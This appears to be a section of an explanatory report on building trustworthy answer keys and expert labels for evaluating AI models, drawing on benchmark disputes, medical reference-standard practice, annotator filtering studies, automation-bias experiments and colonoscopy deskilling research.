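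Models are good at finding suspect answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had wrong keys, and the models' shared answer was right on 61. This method can't find a wrong key when the models make the same mistake, because their answer then matches the key.

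### A model that corrected the physicists

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them for under $3 each on average.

Astra failed only one problem. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case. The problem it failed required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution depended on a loose reading of the question. No other model solved it either.

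These specialists knew their subjects extremely well and had strong reasons to check a solution that others would use as an answer key. They could also resolve the disputes, because anyone competent can redo a calculation line by line. A pharmacist who disagrees with a model's answer about whether a particular patient can risk taking ibuprofen can't settle the matter this way, because there is no calculation to redo.

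Chandra and colleagues also warn that some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so if an expert and Astra made the same mistake, it could have gone unnoticed.

### What a disagreement means when models are good

Suppose a pharmacist answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and is right on 90% of them. A model answers the same questions, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

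| Model's accuracy | Disagreements | Pharmacist is the one who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 340 | 70 (21%) |
| 90% | 180 | 90 (50%) |
| 95% | 140 | 95 (68%) |
| 99% | 108 | 99 (92%) |

When a weak model disagrees with an expert, a developer can treat the expert's label as correct and usually be right. If the model is 95% accurate, the same policy would mark the model's correct answer wrong in two out of three disagreements, and training on the expert's labels would make the model worse on those questions.

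Trusting the model instead isn't safe, because the developer can only learn its accuracy by comparing its answers with labels like the expert's. Each disputed answer needs more than another opinion to support it, such as a proof, a binding ruling or data on large groups of patients.

Looking into the 140 disputes is affordable. A senior pharmacist spending an hour on each would cost about $18,000, at the same pay and margin as before. She would sometimes find that the evidence doesn't settle the question, and those cases shouldn't count for or against the model. She should also recheck a random sample of the answers on which the expert and the model agreed. Five of those would be wrong if their mistakes were unrelated, and probably more, since experts and models read many of the same sources.

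### How medicine builds a reference standard

Medical researchers have dealt with fallible experts for much longer than AI developers have. To test software that looks for lung cancer on scans, a company might first have three radiologists read every scan without seeing the software's output or one another's readings. If they saw the output, they might adopt its mistakes, and the test would then count those mistakes as correct.

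Three readers are better than one if they make different mistakes. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If the same misleading feature fools all three on 5% of scans, and each is still right 90% of the time overall, the majority is right only 94.2% of the time. Adding more readers who are fooled by the same feature cannot raise that above 95%.

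Where the radiologists disagree, they review the scan together or a more senior colleague decides. This step, called adjudication, can find things that a vote misses. *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause et al., 2018) compared majority votes on eye photographs with decisions that retina specialists reached through discussion. The two differed most often because the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of diabetic retinopathy. But a confident specialist can talk colleagues out of a correct reading, so the researchers should save everyone's first answer before the discussion begins.

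The company then compares the panel's decision with what happened to the patient. A biopsy can confirm cancer, but doctors don't biopsy lungs that appear healthy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have cancer and the software flags 15 of those 20. If only flagged patients get a biopsy, nobody learns about the other five, and the software appears to have found every cancer. The company therefore has to follow the remaining patients, often for a year or more, to see who turns out to have cancer. This still leaves some doubt, because a new cancer may develop during that time and pathologists can misread a biopsy.

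Regulators expect companies to explain these choices. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in scans, updated in 2022, accepts several kinds of reference standard, including biopsy, follow-up examinations and the judgment of a panel of clinicians. A company that uses a panel should describe the clinicians' qualifications and how it combined their readings. In *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts ask developers to use the best available methods for creating a reference standard and to understand its limitations.

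An AI developer could follow most of this procedure for drug advice by having pharmacists answer separately, without seeing the chatbot's reply, and then discuss their differences. But drug advice has no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm the answer, so a gold set for it will usually rest on weaker evidence than one for lung cancer, and its users should know that.

### What disappears when dissent is filtered out

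Instead of holding a discussion, many developers take the majority answer or run a program that removes annotators (the people who supply labels) whose answers look unusual. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such programs remove careless workers or people who merely disagree.

Fleisig and colleagues used two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified careless workers ("spammers") with attention checks and other evidence. In one, 123 people had judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were harmful, and 19 of the 123 were spammers. In the other, 207 crowd workers had answered questions about their work, and 40 were spammers. Fleisig's team applied three common filters. One scored people by their average kappa with everyone else, and the other two used more elaborate models of how reliable each person was.

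On the crowd workers' survey, none of the three filters classified people as spammers or genuine annotators more accurately than removing nobody did. On the harm judgments, two filters did better than removing nobody, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of the annotators. As they removed more people, all three eventually moved the average answer away from the genuine annotators' average. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5%, even though 15% to 19% were spammers.

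The filters meant to catch spammers tended to look for erratic answers, but most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out usually gave almost the same answer every time. A filter based on agreement can keep a spammer who always picks the most common answer and remove a thoughtful person with an unusual opinion, because the spammer agrees with the majority more often.

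These were questions of opinion, and the workers were not doctors or lawyers. Where a question has one right answer, frequent disagreement is better evidence of poor work. Still, a pharmacist may be outvoted because she knows something the others don't. Suppose two pharmacists approve ibuprofen for a patient and a third objects because the patient also takes lithium, which ibuprofen can raise to toxic levels. A majority vote records "safe", and an average records 67% approval, which looks like mild uncertainty. Both methods discard her reason for objecting, which was the most valuable information the developer paid for.

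### Experts who follow wrong advice

Independent readings are harder to get if experts work with AI all day. A contractor may secretly paste in a chatbot's answer, and openly provided AI advice can also change what an expert sees.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose.

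| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms that the model had labelled wrongly. A gold set built from such labels would hide many of the model's errors.

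Bad advice from a chatbot can make experts less accurate. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half got sound advice throughout and scored about 85%. The others got advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored about 73%. The trial was small and used written cases, but it suggests that teaching experts about AI doesn't fully protect them from its mistakes.

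Controlled evidence on practising lawyers is thinner. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned upper-level law students to use one of two AI tools or none. Both tools generally improved the students' work, but students who used OpenAI's o1-preview submitted more invented material. The other tool, which searched legal sources, did not noticeably increase such errors.

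### The colonoscopy study

Experts who use AI might also lose skill and do worse without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths on colonoscopy video. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those they did without it in the three months after.

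Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lack of basic training can't explain the drop.

Other causes could explain the drop in adenoma detection. The researchers compared different patients at different times and had no group of doctors who went without the software throughout. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways, or the clinics may have become busier. Three months is also too short to show whether the drop lasted. Doctors who have grown used to a highlighted screen might also pay less attention without it, which is a different problem from forgetting how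 to recognise an adenoma. The result is worrying enough to justify a randomised trial, but it doesn't show that AI makes experts worse in general.

### Evidence that AI makes experts more accurate

Doctors usually do better while using good software. Cesare Hassan and colleagues (2023) combined 21 randomised trials of colonoscopy software and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.0% of patients when they used it and 35.9% when they didn't. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. The evidence is strong because pathologists confirmed the findings in tissue.

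*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, found that a model's predictions can make clinicians' diagnoses more or less accurate. On their own, hospital clinicians correctly diagnosed the cause of patients' breathing failure 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while those from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model didn't help them much.

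A hospital that wants good diagnoses should probably give its doctors good software. But this may gradually make it harder to find doctors who can diagnose without the software, and developers need those doctors to evaluate it. Developers can watch for this problem by having experts judge a few cases with known outcomes each month, without AI, and checking whether their accuracy falls. They could also recruit some experts who rarely use AI at work and compare their labels with the others'.

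### What to record with each label

A bare "unsafe" gives later users no way to tell a careful judgment from a guess, or an old answer from a wrong one. The record for a single label could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who | Pharmacist 27, licensed, nine years in a hospital |
| When | 3 November 2026, 35 minutes |
| Question | Exact wording, including the patient's age and other drugs |
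| What she consulted | Two named databases, with the version and date of each entry; no AI |
| First verdict | Unsafe |
| Confidence | 80% |
| Reason | Patient takes lithium |
| Dissent | Pharmacists 12 and 31 answered "safe"; neither mentioned lithium |
| Final verdict | Unsafe, after discussion on 5 November |
| Evidence behind it | Studies of lithium levels in patients taking similar painkillers |

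The supplier keeps the pharmacist's name separately, so researchers can compare her answers without learning who she is. Signatures and timestamps can protect the record from later changes. Filling in the record might add five minutes to a half-hour question, or about a sixth to the cost.

The list of sources makes errors much easier to trace. If a publisher admits in 2027 that a model drafted one of the database entries and left out a warning, the developer can find every label that relied on that entry and have someone check those labels first.

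Experts' stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often they are right. Of 100 answers that a pharmacist marks as 80% certain, about 80 should prove correct when better evidence is available. If only 60 do, the developer should give her stated confidence less weight. If 95 do, she is more reliable than she thinks.
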